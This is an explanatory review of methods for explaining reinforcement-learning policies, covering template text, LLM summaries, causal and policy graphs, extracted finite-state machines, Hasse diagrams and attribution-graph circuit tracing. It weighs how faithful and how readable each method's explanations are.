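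The method groups all the recorded states in which the policy chose a given action into clusters of similar states. Within each cluster, it keeps only the most common combinations of labels, and the labels they all share form a condition. If the combinations all have a low speed and a high angle but differ in everything else, the condition is "speed is low and angle is high". Each cluster contributes one condition, and the template joins the conditions with "or".

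To measure fidelity, the researchers converted each text into rules that a computer could run. The figures are averages over several settings:

| Task | Method | Conditions | Fidelity | States not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Hayes and Shah | 56.9 | 42.8% | 0% |
| LunarLander | Clustering | 24.4 | 41.4% | 17.2% |
| Antenna tilt | Hayes and Shah | 16.8 | 72.0% | 0% |
| Antenna tilt | Clustering | 17.9 | 72.6% | 3.1% |
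| Cart-pole | Clustering | 13.6 | 73.2% | 1.7% |
| Mountain car | Clustering | 7.6 | 75.1% | 1.5% |

On LunarLander, clustering cut the text by more than half with almost no loss of fidelity. However, the shorter text does not cover 17.2 percent of the recorded states. In those states, the computer used the numerically closest condition, which would be hard for a reader to do. The fidelity figure therefore overstates how informative the shorter text would be to a reader.

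Both LunarLander texts are also long and inaccurate. Each condition is a whole clause that can mention up to eight variables, so even 24.4 conditions is a lot to read. Hayes and Shah's method produced more than five times as many clauses as there were lines in the longest rule set that Lage and colleagues tested, yet it predicted the wrong action more than half the time. The text covered every state but was still unfaithful, because the network often chose different actions in states with the same labels. Neither set of rules could land the spacecraft reliably.

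Hayes and Shah's method produced no text for cart-pole and mountain car because the labels "low" and "high" were too coarse. Mountain car has two variables, position and speed, so there are only four combinations of labels. If the network pushed left at least once in each, the algorithm would merge "position low, speed low" with "position low, speed high" to get "position low". It would get "position high" in the same way, then merge the two and have no conditions left. The answer to "When do you push left?" would be "in any state", which is uninformative, though true in the sense that a left push can occur under any labels.

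The same thing happened with all 16 combinations in cart-pole. Terra and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the common combinations, so their method always produces some text, though not necessarily adequate text. Their cart-pole rules matched the network in nearly three-quarters of states but balanced the pole poorly, because some mistakes came at critical moments.

### Finer categories make longer text

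Replacing "low" and "high" with more categories, such as "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high", lets the text describe the policy more precisely. Terra and colleagues tried this with the clustering method and averaged the results over all four tasks. Recall in this table is the share of an action's states in which the text predicts that action, averaged over the actions, so missing an uncommon action lowers it considerably:

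| Categories per variable | Conditions | Fidelity | Recall | States not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 74.7% | 62.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 15.7 | 78.5% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 17.6 | 76.8% | 70.3% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 20.3 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 21.3 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 20.6 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 6.7% |

Going from two categories to six made the text 44 percent longer and raised recall by almost 16 percentage points. Fidelity rose by only about 5 points, so the text mainly got better at describing less common actions. With seven categories, the text became slightly shorter and less accurate, and it left more states uncovered.

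For mountain car, the text may save little over listing every combination of categories. The two variables have six categories each, which gives only 36 combinations, and the text averaged 21.1 conditions. A reader might prefer a six-by-six table with an action in each cell.

The boundary between categories also affects how faithful the text is to the network. On LunarLander, splitting each variable into "low" and "high" at its median gave a fidelity of 33.8 percent, while choosing the boundary that best separated the network's actions gave 49 percent. The two methods produced texts of almost the same length, with 24.4 and 24.5 conditions.

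But the boundary that best fits the network's actions may mislead the reader. For the antennas, an expert might define a high signal-to-noise ratio as anything above 13 decibels, while the recorded actions separate more cleanly at 10. If the software moves the boundary to 10, the text becomes more faithful to the network, but an engineer who reads "high" in the usual sense will misunderstand it. Printing the number would prevent this, though it would add a few words.

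Text can also become vaguer without becoming shorter. When Terra and colleagues set the clustering method to keep every combination in a cluster instead of the most common 90 percent, the number of conditions stayed at 15.9, but recall fell from 57.8 to 48.4 percent. They attribute the drop to outliers. A likely mechanism is that one unusual state can keep the states in a cluster from all sharing a label, so the method drops that label and the condition applies to many more states than it should.

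### Explanations that sound right

Language models have made it easier to ask the questions. Terra and colleagues use one to turn a user's question into a database query, so the user doesn't have to follow a template. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five language-model agents to pass each question to a suitable explanation tool. Writing the answers is harder. When Terra and colleagues asked three fairly small models to describe the filtered data, the models omitted some of it and misreported other parts, so the researchers went back to a template.

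Researchers generated plausible explanations well before today's language models. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining an agent's actions as if a person had performed them. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to explain moves in Frogger, using the reasons 60 players gave for more than 2,000 moves.

One version of the network received only the area around the frog as input, and another received the whole board. When the frog moved right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The second version's was that a more central position would leave more time to react. Both reasons are sensible, but the networks produced them by imitating what people say about such moves, without examining how the player had decided. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales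 need not reveal an agent's real decision process.

When people compared the two styles, 48 said the longer, more detailed rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the shorter ones. However, the moves they saw came from human players, so the comparison can't show whether either style described an agent's policy correctly.

Large language models can summarise a whole policy without human explanations collected for the purpose. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, recorded 50 episodes from each of seven agents in small grid-worlds, turned every observation and action into words, and gave the text to GPT-4 Turbo to summarise. To check the summaries, they asked six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to write their own after watching two-minute videos of the agents. The model's summaries contained 81 percent of the points the students made,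 and the students agreed with 82 percent of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half.

None of the students accepted the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The model had only the agent's observations and actions, so it had no evidence of any checking. Other statements were accurate but vague. According to the summary of an agent that dodges moving balls, the agent avoids them effectively but sometimes makes unnecessary turns when the balls are close together. This gives a fair impression of the agent, but nobody could use it to predict the next turn.

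Admoni and colleagues had to choose how vague the summaries should be. They generated ten for each agent and measured how similar the summaries were in meaning. The most typical summaries made more general statements, while the less typical ones included details that applied only in particular situations. The researchers chose the fifth most typical as a compromise.

We can't tell from the students' agreement how faithful the summaries are in unusual states, because two minutes of video may not include any. For example, according to one summary, an agent earns near-maximal rewards, but in 500 test episodes the agent averaged 0.73 out of a possible 1 and failed to unlock the door 7 percent of the time.

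In a larger study of 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred the text to a video of selected clips. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent, those with text did not do significantly better than those with video. One participant liked that the text explained why the agent turned unexpectedly, although that explanation could only be a guess.

### Giving the model a decision path

A language model has less to guess if it is given the conditions behind a decision. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, first distil the policy into a decision tree with DAgger. To explain an action, they take the path from the root to the leaf for that state, write out its conditions, and ask the language model to explain the action using them.

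They tested this on two robots that search 20 rooms for victims, some of them trapped under rubble. In some states, the same move makes sense for a robot that clears rubble as soon as it finds it and for one that explores every room first. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations by hand for each combination in this table, which shows how often they identified the robot's strategy:

| What GPT-4 received | Robot that clears rubble first | Robot that explores first |
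|---|---|---|
| The decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the robot's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| No information about its behaviour | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that a rescue robot would rescue people as soon as possible. This was often right when the robot behaved conventionally, but never when it didn't. Explanations based on common sense are therefore least reliable when a policy has learned something strange, which is when people most need an explanation.

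Zhang and colleagues also checked the explanations for invented facts and found far fewer when the model had the decision path. Examples of past behaviour didn't reliably help. In some cases, GPT-4 invented more facts with them than with no information about the robot's behaviour, apparently because it was more cautious when it had less information.

These tests used hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the robots' true aims. Explaining a neural policy would add errors from distillation. The method also explains only one decision at a time. When a robot was about to reach its goal, the path often contained nothing about what would happen next. At that point, GPT-4 predicted the rubble-clearing robot's next action correctly only 40 percent of the time with the path-based explanation, compared with 75 percent with the example-based one.

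In a study, 29 participants predicted a robot's next move better with the language model's path-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on examples, or a plain list of the conditions on the path. They did about as well with explanations by a human expert. The plain list came from the same path, so the language model helped by editing the information in it.

However, the participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. They also didn't significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the example-based ones. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different robot.

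## Why do graphs of an agent's behaviour become hard to read?

A text summary usually answers one question, such as when a robot returns to base. A graph can show many situations at once and what each one leads to. Researchers have tried several kinds of graph, and the nodes and arrows mean something different in each:

| Graph | A node is | An arrow is |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | a variable, such as the size of an army | an action through which one variable affects another |
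| Policy graph | a group of states that the agent treats alike | an action and the group it leads to |
| Finite-state machine | a state of the network's memory, with the action it triggers | an observation that changes the memory |
| Hasse diagram | a completed task | a requirement that one task comes before another |

Unlike an attribution graph, which traces a language model's internal calculation, these graphs show only the agent's behaviour. They become hard to read when they have too many nodes, but with fewer nodes, each one covers situations that have less in common and may have more arrows leading out of it.

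### Causal graphs

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explained an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II. Their graph is a DAG with nine variables and four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. One path through it looks like this:

```
workers        ── build supply depots ──>  supply depots
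supply depots  ── train marines ──>        army size
army size      ── attack ──>               enemy units destroyed
```

The researchers drew the arrows by hand. While the agent trained, their software learned the equations that go with them, such as how the number of supply depots changes when the agent builds more.

To answer "Why did you build supply depots?", the software starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the variables that earn reward. The resulting explanation is that the agent built them to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the software includes only the first and last steps to avoid overwhelming the reader.

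To answer "Why didn't you build barracks?", the software estimates the conditions in which building barracks would have been the best choice and compares them with the current state. In the researchers' example, the agent has one supply depot but the estimated conditions include three, so the answer is that more supply depots are the priority for now.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. After watching clips of the game, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90. A group that saw only which variable an action was likely to increase averaged 8.97, and a group with no explanation averaged 8.53. Both differences from the causal group were statistically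 significant, but the causal explanations didn't significantly increase trust in the agent.

The fourth group saw a more detailed version of the causal graph and averaged 10.20, which wasn't significantly different from the scores with the simpler graph or with no explanation. It's therefore unclear from this study whether the extra detail helped or hurt. Participants saw only the part of the graph relevant to their question, along with a sentence of text, so the study also doesn't show that people can read a whole causal graph.

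The graph stays small partly because it describes how the game works, not how the network makes decisions. A much larger network playing the same game could have the same nine-variable graph. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the answers therefore explain why an action would be good, not why the agent chose it.

More variables make the graph much harder to draw because someone has to decide whether each pair needs an arrow. Nine variables make 36 pairs, while the 180 variables in the object-based version of Seaquest make 16,110. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing the graph in advance is a weakness. Saulières describes two later systems that learn a sparse causal graph from experience, so people don't have to draw it, but they may still be unable to read it.

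### Adding a decision tree to the causal graph

*Distal Explanations* combines causal chains with a decision tree that imitates the policy. Its explanations also include the later action that the current one makes possible. For example, an agent may train marines so that it can attack. This idea came from a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour and often mentioned what it would do next.

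The method takes the conditions on the tree's path to the chosen action and removes any variable that isn't on that action's causal chain. A separate network predicts the later action. In one resulting explanation, the agent trains marines to enable an attack because the army is smaller than the optimal 18 units.

To keep the explanations short, the tree has only as many leaves as there are actions. On StarCraft II, a tree with four leaves predicted the agent's action correctly 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for a tree with no size limit. On the other five tasks, the small tree was never more than four percentage points worse. But the unlimited tree kept splitting until each leaf contained only one action, so it may have fitted noise in the training data. A tree of intermediate size might have beaten both.

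A tree with one leaf per action can also represent only one reason for each action. Suppose a delivery robot returns to base either because its battery is low or because the building is closing. The tree needs two "return" leaves if each question tests one variable.

A study with 90 people compared these explanations with purely causal ones in three scenarios built in StarCraft II. When participants cooperated with the agent on a building task, they chose the right action 81 percent of the time with the new explanations, 50 percent with causal ones and 46 percent with none. In the other two scenarios, a battle and a rescue, the new explanations beat the causal ones by about ten percentage points, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers drew the causal graphs by hand for every task and warn that this may become infeasible in larger domains.

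### Graphs of grouped states

A policy graph describes the agent's behaviour more directly. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced a version called an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node stands for many states, and the algorithm forms the nodes by splitting large groups of states instead of merging individual ones.

It starts with one group for each action. Within each group, it checks how much each yes-or-no feature of the state affects the expected return. The importance of feature f is the size of

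$$I_f = (\bar V_{f=0} - \bar V_{f=1})\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where the two V terms are the average expected returns of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. Suppose half the states have the feature, with an average return of −6, and the other half average −2. The importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. In their experiments, Topin and Veloso kept splitting groups until no feature had an importance above 1, so they would split this one.

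The algorithm then draws the arrows from recorded steps. If 30 of the 100 recorded steps from one group lead to another group, the arrow between them has a probability of 0.3.

Because the algorithm checks one feature at a time, it can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. Suppose a robot needs two more steps to finish a delivery when two doors are both open or both shut, and six when one is open and the other is shut. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is four steps whether a given door is open or shut. If the robot's next action is also the same in all four, the algorithm puts them in one node, even though the robot has three times as many steps left in some as in others.

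Topin and Veloso used PrereqWorld to test how the graph grows. In this task, which they invented, an agent manufactures items that require other items. Each of m items is either present or absent, so there are 2^m states. They increased m from 5 to 30, raising the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than m. *Distal Explanations* later described the graph as growing linearly while the state space grows exponentially.

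Topin and Veloso showed this result only on one family of tasks, in which they kept the expected number of steps to finish close to 2m. A task with 30 items took about 60 steps despite having a billion states. They suggest that the graph's size depends more on the number of steps than on the number of states, so it might grow much faster on tasks that become longer or more varied. They calculated the policies with an exact method, so these weren't neural networks and had none of the training quirks that may have enlarged the mountain-car tree.

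Even a small graph can take a lot of data to build. For each graph in this test, Topin and Veloso recorded transitions from half of the unfinished states, or about 268 million for 30 items. Smaller samples may be enough for some purposes. With 15 items and a tenth of the unfinished states, the graphs identified the important features more than 93 percent of the time. But the paper reports no test of whether people could read the graphs.

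### Choosing the size of the graph

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose how many nodes to see. The method records fewer than 500 steps and scatters artificial points at random among the recorded states. It then trains a decision tree to tell the recorded states from the artificial points. Each leaf that isolates a dense patch of recorded states becomes a node in the policy graph. A shallower tree gives fewer, broader nodes.

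The method can also choose the depth automatically by minimising

$$\text{value error} + \text{action entropy} + \alpha \times \text{number of nodes}.$$

Value error measures how badly the arrows predict the expected return from each node. Action entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action within each node and rises if it takes a mixture. The last term adds α for every node. If α is 0.1, a graph with five extra nodes scores better only if it lowers the other two terms by more than 0.5 in total. The formula makes the trade-off between size and accuracy clear, but a person still has to choose α, and the formula doesn't show how many nodes a reader can handle.

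Users also write predicates such as "the car is moving fast", which the software uses to label the nodes. In a study, people using these graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the best earlier method. Much of this difference may come from the labels, since the nodes in Topin and Veloso's graphs have no verbal descriptions, and people also preferred meaningful names in classification trees.

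Five hundred steps is only the length of one perfect cart-pole episode, so a graph built from them may omit rare situations, however many nodes the user asks for.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, added two numbers to each node: how long the agent would take to reach its goal from there and how likely it was to fail. At least 68.2 percent of users felt more confident that they understood the agent after asking three "what if" questions. This doesn't show whether they understood it better, and the extra numbers mean users have more to read at every node.

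### Machines extracted from a network's memory

Recurrent neural policies carry a memory from one step to the next. This memory is a list of continuous numbers, so it can take an enormous number of values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such policies into graphs by replacing the memory with a short code.

They trained a small network to compress the policy's memory into a code made only of −1, 0 and 1 and then reconstruct the original numbers from that code. They trained another to do the same for the policy's observations. After inserting both into the policy and retraining it where necessary, they recorded it playing. Every memory code that appeared became a node, and every observation code that moved the policy from one memory code to another became a label on an arrow. A code with 64 parts has about 3.4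 × 10^30 possible values, but the policies used at most a few thousand.

A standard algorithm then merged nodes wherever this wouldn't change the machine's behaviour. Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of code lengths for each Atari game, which account for the ranges in this table:

| Game | Nodes before merging | Nodes after merging | Types of observation after merging | Machine's score | Network's score |
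|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 | 773 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,820 |

Some of these machines are easy to explain. The Freeway policy always moves up, and the Bowling policy repeats a fixed series of moves regardless of what is on the screen. But the small Breakout machines score only about half as much as the network. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machine doesn't press it because the compression lost this rare but important situation.

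The node counts also leave out much of what a reader needs to know. A Boxing machine with 14 nodes and 119 types of observation has a transition table with up to 1,666 entries. Each type of observation is a code that may cover many different screens, and the code doesn't show what those screens have in common. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises this objection to the method, and Koul and colleagues left interpreting the codes to future research.

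### What the merged nodes left out

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, revisited these machines because they found the smallest ones hard to understand. In Pong and Bowling, a single node covered frames that looked completely different to a person. The merging algorithm preserved the machine's behaviour but did not ensure that the merged nodes matched anything a reader would recognise. The smallest Pong machine in the earlier paper has one node for each of its three actions, so a node shows little more than which button to press.

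Danesh and colleagues started from the large machines instead. They replaced any run of nodes with no choices by a single arrow, which left only the decision points, where the next step depends on what the policy sees. They then removed the branches at these points one by one and kept each removal if the score hardly changed. These are their results with the shorter codes:

| Task | Nodes in the original machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Nodes in the smallest machine |
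|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |

In all seven Atari games studied, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score. In one Pong machine, the only branch depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and the branch didn't affect the result. These versions of the games always respond to the same moves in the same way, so a fixed list of moves can win. The list would probably fail if the game started differently.

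The pruned machine also no longer describes the network exactly, because the network did use those branches. The earlier analysis had concluded that the Pong policy needed no memory and could react to the screen, but the pruned machine can play from memory alone. Both get a perfect score because, when a game always unfolds the same way, the screen and the memory carry much the same information.

Acrobot is the clearest case of a smaller graph being harder to understand. The agent has to swing a two-part arm upwards by applying force at the joint in the middle. The smallest machine has three nodes, each leading to both of the others, and the researchers tried several times to describe how it worked but couldn't. The pruned machine has four nodes, but the researchers could explain it easily. It pushes one way until the lower part of the arm can't rise any further, then pushes the other way.

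Their pruned cart-pole machine resembles the invented rule about pushing in the direction the pole is tipping. It mostly alternates between left and right, and switches from left to right when the pole's angular velocity becomes positive.

Pruning hardly helped with LunarLander, where the policy depends on its observations. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions, such as which engine the lander fires first, but found it difficult to describe the whole machine concisely. When they added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes mostly used different nodes. They couldn't tell whether the method had failed to group similar situations, which only a better method could fix, or the policies had memorised many separate patterns, which would call for training them differently.

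### Hasse diagrams for teams

Boggess, Kraus and Feng avoid grouping states in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They record only which tasks the robots complete and in what order. Suppose robot 1 finishes task A, robot 2 finishes task B, and then they do task C together:

```
start ──> A (robot 1) ──┐
                        ├──> C (robots 1 and 2)
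start ──> B (robot 2) ──┘
```

The diagram has no arrow between A and B because neither robot knows which task finished first. The algorithm adds each robot's tasks in turn, reuses a node when robots share a task, and deletes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

The case with the most tasks has four robots and 19 tasks in a warehouse. Its diagram has 19 arrows and 20 nodes, one for each task and one for the start. The number of nodes doesn't depend on how complicated the robots' movements are. A set of policy graphs for the same case, one for each robot, has 1,274 nodes and 1,270 arrows in total.

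However, each Hasse diagram covers only one episode, while the policy graphs cover 100. In a search-and-rescue task with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams. With eight nodes each, these diagrams have 800 nodes in total, more than the 534 in the policy graphs. The top three diagrams would describe only 3 percent of the episodes.

Variation between episodes also affects answers in text. When the researchers used the warehouse diagrams to explain when robots complete a task, the answer contained 153 conditions, each a possible requirement rather than a definite one. The new method's answer was shorter than the policy graphs' answer, which had 267 conditions, but it was still too long to read easily.

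In a study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with policy graphs. The new summaries showed a table of who did what and a list of rules about the order of tasks. The study is good evidence that the information in a Hasse diagram helps people answer questions, but it didn't test whether people can read the diagram itself.

### Why fewer nodes can mean a harder graph

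Merging nodes in a graph may not reduce the number of arrows. Suppose an agent repeats a loop of 20 states. Each state has one arrow leaving it, so the graph is a ring and is easy to follow. If we merge the states into five nodes of four states each, the 20 arrows can connect every node to each of the other four. The agent still repeats the same loop, but a reader who knows only the current node has a one-in-four chance of guessing the next.

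Some arrows in this five-node graph will cross however it is laid out. A graph with n nodes (three or more) can avoid crossings only if at most 3n − 6 pairs of nodes are connected. That limit is 24 of the 45 possible pairs for 10 nodes, and 54 of 190 for 20 nodes. A graph can therefore become tangled even when its number of nodes seems manageable.

The Acrobot graph had only three nodes, which can always be connected without crossings, so something else must have made it hard to read. Likely causes are that every node led to every other node and that each arrow combined many different observations. None of these studies compared graphs with the same nodes but different numbers of crossings, so we can't tell from them how much crossings add to the difficulty.

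Merging states into one node doesn't make a graph harder to read when the states share a meaning that people can easily name. The decision diagram for parity, for example, stays readable because each node stands for an odd or even number of 1s so far. But in a trained policy, the states that lead to the same action may have nothing else in common.

A designer can also leave the graph unmerged and show only part of it. Boggess and colleagues think a policy graph with hundreds of states and transitions is too complex for people, so their 2022 method summarises only the most probable path. In their example, that path has eight states. If each of the seven steps between them had a 90 percent chance of happening, the agent would follow the whole path in 48 percent of episodes.

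## What happens when the policy is a large language model?

Researchers don't usually try to turn a whole language model into a decision tree, because even the smallest possible tree would be too large to read. A tree needs at least one leaf for every action the policy can take, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs at least 100,000 leaves. That is about ten times the number of nodes in VIPER's largest tree, and it allows only one set of conditions for choosing each token.

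Choosing the tree's questions is a bigger problem. They could be about which token is in each position, but one extra word at the start of a prompt moves all the later tokens, so the tree would need new branches for a text that means the same thing. They could instead be about meaning, such as whether the text is a request for the capital of Texas, but answering that takes something like a language model. The tree would then be short only because most of the computation happened in another network, much like the crossroads tree whose question is whether the policy gives a green light.

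Researchers therefore explain smaller parts of the computation, such as how a model chose one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a way to do this with an attribution graph, which shows the internal features that contributed to the token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

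### How circuit tracing works

One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The output is the same either way, so the researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell which happened.

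A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The researchers therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces the output of the neuron layers using a much larger set of features. Training penalises both inaccurate output and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active for each token. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly. Some of the features active on the Dallas prompt respond to Texas, for example, and others make the model more likely to output the name of a capital.

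The transcoder makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction that makes up the difference from the original model. They also hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning that each token keeps drawing on the same earlier tokens, and do the same for a scaling step between layers. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

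$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where a is how active feature s is and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2.

These contributions are the arrows of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likeliest output tokens. There are far too many arrows to read, so the software removes the nodes and arrows that matter least. It first ignores the signs of the contributions and converts them into shares, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1. Suppose Dallas features supply 40 percent of the input to a Texas feature, which supplies 50 percent of the input to "Austin". That path has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.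 If the matrix P holds the shares, the software can add up paths of every length at once:

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand.

Finally, a researcher groups features that play a similar role. This is part of the result for the Dallas prompt:

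```
"Dallas"  ──> Texas ─────────────┐
                                 ├──> output "Austin"
"capital" ──> output a capital ──┘
```

The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut. To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

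### How large are the graphs?

A raw graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows. But the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too many to interpret at once.

They show the trade-off for one prompt, in which a smaller 18-layer model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

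| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes, much as VIPER needed a far larger tree to gain its last point in Pong. The 236 nodes explain only how the model completed an acronym, which most people would explain in a sentence.

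The diagram for Dallas is readable because the researchers condensed it by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the kinds of group they needed. Grouping is necessary partly because the features are often more specific than a reader wants. On another acronym prompt, three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, although all that matters there is that it starts with D. In another test, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder can reproduce the model more accurately but leave the reader with more features to group.

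An attribution graph is a local explanation. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a global one, using the feature-to-feature connections that stay the same on every prompt. Many of the strongest connections made no sense because they linked features that are never active together, so the connections have no effect. The results were clearer for the features involved in adding two numbers below 100. Most of those connections were interpretable, but the 18-layer model still had 2,931 prominent features for this one skill. The network adds by combining many rough rules, such as one for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer.

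### What the graphs leave out

When the researchers replaced the neuron layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, without corrections, the resulting model's top choice of token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80 percent confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. Corrections make the outputs match exactly, but they appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. On one prompt, a request for malicious code disguised with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

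The average error in reproducing the neuron layers was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features, with 235 active per token compared with 88. This fits the idea that more capable models need larger explanations. But the two transcoders also had different training data and sparsity settings, which may account for some of the difference in error.

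Because the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed, it also can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose option B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

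Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. They have read many of these graphs, but their conclusion depends on the features they used, because a description that is enormous in one language can be short in another, as with parity.

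When the method works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in less than ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. Checking that picture can take longer. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says the whole process takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

### From one token to an agent's run

A language model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens while it reads files, plans and issues commands. If a run has 5,000 tokens, with one graph per token, and each graph takes one or two hours to read, reading them all would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours, or roughly two and a half to five years of full-time work. If the success rate were the same as for Haiku, about three-quarters of the graphs would give no satisfying insight.

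The graphs also grow during a run, because each token can depend on everything before it. With 235 active features per token, a 10-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes before pruning, and up to 2.8 million pairs of nodes that could be connected. A 5,000-token text has nearly 1.2 million feature nodes and up to 690 billion pairs. Pruning might reduce the larger graph to a readable size, but nobody has shown that it would keep the important parts.

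Most tokens in a run don't need an explanation. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a file could start with the token that names the file. But the graph for that token may show only that the model copied the name from its own earlier reasoning, just as it copied "Sally". The investigator would then have to trace the earlier token, and perhaps another before that.

A model can also make a decision before it writes anything about it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a rhyming couplet by the model Haiku whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. An explanation that covered only the step where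 the model wrote the final word would leave out the earlier step where it chose that word.

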